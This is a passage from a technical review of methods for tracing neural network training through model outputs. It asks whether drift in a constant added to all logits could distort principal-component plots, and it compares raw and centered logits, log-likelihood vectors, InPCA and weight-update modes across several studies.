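Over a full vocabulary, the middle terms cancel and the last term counts $K$ times. With one logit per position, the last term counts only once, so a tiny drift can't dominate the total. But the middle term remains, so drift can hide learning. For example, if the centered logit rises by 2 while the common component falls by 2, the recorded logit doesn't change.

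The training setup allowed the constant to drift. It used AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, at a constant learning rate of 0.001. The decay alone would have shrunk the final layer's average row to 8% of its initial length by the end of training. However, Adam can lengthen this row faster than weight decay shrinks it, as Stollenwerk and colleagues found in other models. Hoogland and colleagues don't report the mean logit, so we don't know how far it drifted in their run.

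### Are the turning points real?

Hoogland and colleagues plotted the first three principal components, which explained 78% of the variance, in pairs and looked for moments when the smoothed path turned in all three plots. At each point they drew the circle that follows the curve most closely. Where many neighbouring points have nearly the same circle, the path behaves as if it were orbiting the circle's centre. If this happens at the same time in all three plots, and the three centres are projections of a single point, they call that point a *form*. A sharp corner in one of the plots also counts. They found two forms, at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps.

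Requiring the plots to agree helps rule out artefacts of smoothing or of a single projection. It doesn't rule out artefacts of the constant added to all the logits, because drift in that constant changes the path itself, and a turn in the drift could appear in several plots.

Better evidence comes from a second measure, the *local learning coefficient*. It estimates how freely the weights near a checkpoint can vary without raising the loss, with lower values meaning more freedom. It is calculated from losses, so the constant added to the logits doesn't affect it. Plateaus in this coefficient divided training into five stages, with boundaries at 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps. One of the two forms came 500 steps after the second boundary, and the other came 700 steps after the fourth.

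This match is only moderate evidence. A step chosen at random from the first 20,000 has a 28% chance of falling within 700 steps of one of the four boundaries, so two matches could be a coincidence.

The stages themselves have more support. The model learned which tokens tend to follow each other by step 900, then learned common longer sequences. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it developed *induction heads* and the attention heads they depend on. Induction heads let the model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Hoogland and colleagues tracked these changes through losses and attention patterns, which don't depend on the constant either.

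*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2024 study, reports the same stage boundaries and defines them by the local learning coefficient alone. Its main method has four steps, none of which uses principal components of the outputs. A shift in the logits could therefore have changed the plots and forms in the 2024 version, but not the stages.

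Losses on single tokens provide some independent support for the first form. Hoogland and colleagues identify it with a turn that Olsson and colleagues had already observed in the first two components of their own models. Olsson and colleagues saved fewer checkpoints, so the turn looked like a sharp corner in their plots. A drifting constant can't have caused it, because their matrix contained losses, which the constant doesn't affect. Language models can therefore make such turns without the constant, but we don't know how much it contributed to the turn in the smaller model, because nobody has analysed that model's checkpoints in both ways.

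### Could the constant explain what the forms contain?

A form, like a checkpoint, has one entry for each of the 10,000 positions. To interpret the forms, Hoogland and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the entries, divided by their standard deviation and examined the most extreme values. In the first form, large positive entries mostly belonged to positions where the next token began with a space, which usually means a new word, and large negative entries mostly belonged to positions where it didn't. In the second form, many extreme entries belonged to positions where a pair of tokens from earlier in the text was about to repeat.

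The subtraction removes a drift that is identical at every position, but not a separate constant for each position. For example, standardization turns the entries 3, 0 and −3 into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the constant at the second position rises by 6, the entries become 3, 6 and −3, and standardization turns them into 0.27, 1.07 and −1.34. The second position now has the largest positive value, although no prediction has changed.

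The common component could produce the "new word next" pattern without any change in the predictions. At any one position, it is the same for every token that could follow, so it can't favour tokens that begin with a space. But the analysis compares different positions, and the common component depends on the internal vector, which may well encode whether the current token ends a word. If the component rose at the ends of words and fell in the middle of them, the same pattern would appear.

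There is no evidence that this happened. Repeating the analysis with log-probabilities at the same 10,000 positions would test whether it did, without changing the number of columns.

### Regression outputs that the loss ignores

Regression networks trained with squared error have no arbitrary constant in their outputs, but an output matrix can still contain numbers that the loss does not use. Hoogland and colleagues also analysed a transformer that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples. Each of its 1,024 probe sequences contained eight examples, written as 16 vectors of five numbers. The network's output had the same shape, and all 80 numbers per sequence went into the matrix, although the loss used only eight of them.

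The other 72 numbers, 90% of the columns, could change without directly affecting the loss. For 64 of them, the relevant rows of the final layer never received a gradient and, without weight decay, kept their random initial values. Those 64 outputs changed only because training changed the features. The first three components explained 65%, 8% and 5% of the variance in this matrix, but some of that variance may reflect the network's internal state and not its predictions.

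Carroll and colleagues avoided the problem by recording only the predictions. They found that networks trained on a moderate number of different tasks first behaved like ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks, and later specialized in their training tasks. Because the recorded outputs are all predictions, an analyst can place ridge regression in the same space and measure each checkpoint's distance from it directly.

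### Log-likelihoods of whole texts

Kishino and colleagues computed log-likelihood vectors for Pythia models of five sizes, using public checkpoints from the start of training to step 143,000. For the smallest size, they used seven runs with different random seeds. They converted squared distances between the double-centered vectors into estimates of the KL divergence and divided these by the average text length. The result is a scale in bits per byte:

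| Comparison | Typical KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training but after warm-up | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Final 410-million-weight models with different seeds | About 0.1 |
| Final models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
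| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

Early in training, 1,000 steps can move a model by about the distance between two finished models with different seeds. These distances leave out the overall improvement in log-likelihood, because row centering removes it.

Kishino and colleagues also compared the movement of the weights with the movement of the log-likelihood vectors. From a starting step $t_0$, they fitted the power law

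$$\text{squared distance} \propto |t - t_0|^{c}.$$

An ordinary random walk has an exponent of $c = 1$, so ten times as many steps lead to ten times the squared distance. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the exponent was between 0.83 and 1.1 for the weights, depending on the model size, and between 0.15 and 0.33 for the log-likelihood vectors. With an exponent of 0.2, ten times as many steps increase the squared distance by a factor of only 1.6, so the models' behaviour had largely settled while their weights were still moving.

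Kishino and colleagues explain this by noting that many different weights produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Moving the average row of the final layer has the same effect, although they don't discuss it.

Using raw logits could have hidden this finding. Suppose the squared distance for the centered logits grows with an exponent of 0.2, the common component follows a random walk, and both contribute equally to the total squared distance after 1,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, the total would be 5.8 times as large, and a fit to the two totals would give an exponent of 0.76. An analyst would conclude that behaviour was drifting almost as freely as the weights.

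The exponents come from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, so each fit covers only about ten distances. A low exponent could also mean that each checkpoint differs from a slowly changing average by its own random fluctuation. Even neighbouring checkpoints would then be some minimum distance apart, and distances would grow little with time. In that case too, behaviour would have mostly settled.

To check whether the logarithm caused the low exponents, Kishino and colleagues repeated the fit on the same checkpoints with exponentiated coordinates. The exponents changed by at most 0.01, but a change this small may be nearly automatic. They had already rescaled the coordinates so that squared distances equal KL divergences in bits per byte. A divergence of 0.05, spread over 10,000 texts, corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.002 per text. For numbers close to zero, $e^q$ is almost exactly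 $1 + q$, so exponentiating barely changes the distances. If they exponentiated the rescaled coordinates, as their notation suggests, the test couldn't have detected an effect of the logarithm.

### Probabilities and InPCA

Mao and colleagues compared image classifiers by their probabilities, so shifting the logits could not have changed their results. Their method, *intensive principal component analysis* (InPCA), starts from distances instead of columns of outputs.

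1. For each pair of checkpoints, compute the Bhattacharyya distance on every probe input and average it over the inputs.
2. Put the averages into a table $D$ with one row and one column per checkpoint, and treat them as squared distances.
3. Compute $W = -\tfrac12 R D R$, where $R$ is the matrix that removes checkpoint means.
4. Find the eigenvectors of $W$, which give the positions of the checkpoints along each component.

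If $D$ contained squared Euclidean distances, $W$ would be the inner-product matrix of ordinary principal component analysis, and the results would be the same. But Bhattacharyya distances can't always be embedded in Euclidean space.

For example, three checkpoints might assign two classes probabilities of (0.9999, 0.0001), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.0001, 0.9999). The Bhattacharyya distance from the middle checkpoint to each of the others is 0.337, and the distance between the outer two is 3.91. If these were squared distances, the lengths would be 0.58, 0.58 and 1.98. No triangle has these side lengths, because the two shorter sides add up to only 1.16.

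InPCA handles this by allowing negative eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.96 and −0.43. The two outer checkpoints have the same position along the second component, so their squared distance of 3.91 comes entirely from the first. Differences along the second component subtract from the squared distance, so the squared distance from the middle checkpoint to either end is 0.978 − 0.641 = 0.337, the correct value. A plot of components with negative eigenvalues can therefore mislead a reader who judges distances by eye.

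Using probabilities has another advantage, because the correct labels can appear in the plot as a point. A perfect prediction gives the correct class a probability of 1, which would require infinite differences between logits. The overlap between this prediction and a checkpoint's is $\sqrt{p_c}$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct class, so the Bhattacharyya distance between them is

$$-\log \sqrt{p_c} = -\tfrac12 \log p_c,$$

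or half the cross-entropy loss. The distance from a checkpoint to the correct labels is therefore half its average loss on the probe set.

Mao and colleagues found that networks with different architectures, sizes, optimizers and regularization followed paths on the same low-dimensional surface. Architecture visibly changed the path, while most other choices had little influence. Larger networks moved along a similar surface to smaller ones, but faster.

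Some similarity is expected, since most classifiers begin near a uniform prediction and end near the correct labels. Mao and colleagues therefore also started networks from very different predictions and found that these still approached the solution along a similar surface. However, the Bhattacharyya distance gives little weight to improbable classes, so networks could rank those classes differently and still appear close together. The result therefore doesn't imply that centered logits would be equally low-dimensional.

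### Three measures of the same outputs

Honarvar scored the same outputs by centered logits, KL divergence and top predictions, and the three measures sometimes disagreed sharply. Honarvar also subtracted each checkpoint's weights from the next checkpoint's and used singular value decomposition to find the principal components of these weight updates, called *modes*. The derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights then gives each mode's effect on the logits. Honarvar added up the effects of a few modes along the training path to estimate how the outputs changed.

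For Pythia-70M, 51 checkpoints gave 50 modes. Honarvar used the centered logits for the token after each of 128 test texts. $R^2$ is the share of the squared change in centered logits that the estimate reproduces. The other two measures compare the estimated final predictions with those of the trained model. Honarvar ranked the modes both by their effect on the outputs and by how much the weights moved along them:

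| Modes kept | Ranked by | $R^2$ of centered logits | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Effect on outputs | 0.728 | 58.3 | 0% |
| 5 | Movement of weights | 0.134 | 22.1 | 8.6% |
| 20 | Effect on outputs | 0.967 | 27.4 | 0% |
| 20 | Movement of weights | 0.945 | 43.7 | 0% |
| 50 | All modes | 0.9998 | 0.146 | 77.3% |

With five modes, ranking modes by their effect on the outputs is much better when measured by centered logits but much worse when measured by KL divergence. With 20 modes, it is better on both measures. However, an estimate that reproduces 97% of the squared change in centered logits never predicts the correct top token.

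The disagreement comes from the number of improbable tokens. An $R^2$ of 0.967 leaves a typical error of 18% of the typical change in a logit. This is a good match across the vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, but the top prediction depends on small differences between a few of them. When Honarvar used the complete updates to compute the effects more precisely, $R^2$ rose only from 0.99981 to 0.999997, while agreement on the top token rose from 77.3% to 97.7%.

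Without centering, the first measure could have been even less informative. If most of the squared change in the raw logits came from a drifting constant, an estimate could score well by reproducing little more than the drift.

This concern applies to Honarvar's smaller language tasks, such as copying a token or continuing a repeated pattern. The analysis used all the logits at the last position, and Honarvar mentions centering for only one set of additional checks. Honarvar measured how many modes mattered using the *participation ratio*, which equals the number of modes if all contribute equally and is lower if a few dominate. At step 50,000 it averaged 3.8 for copying, 11.0 for continuing a pattern and 13.0 for memorizing random labels. A mode that raised all the logits equally would count toward this ratio, although it wouldn't affect any prediction.

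The constant could probably change less in these networks than in a large language model trained with Adam. Honarvar trained them with gradient descent, which keeps the average row of the final layer fixed, so the constant could change only when the features changed.

Honarvar also retrained the pattern-task model from the same initial weights while blocking all movement along the leading mode. After 7,000 steps, accuracy on new sequences was 29.8%, compared with 95.7% in normal training. Blocking a mode with similar weight movement but a smaller effect on the outputs left accuracy at 89.1%. Adding the same constant to every logit can't change accuracy, so the leading mode must have contributed to learning, even if the constant influenced how Honarvar ranked the modes.

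None of these studies computed principal components of the same checkpoints from both raw and centered logits, so the constant's effect on published plots remains unmeasured. Honarvar compared estimates of one model's final outputs, not its path through training. Kishino and colleagues also used Pythia, but their smallest model has 410 million weights and Honarvar's has 70 million, so their results describe different checkpoints.
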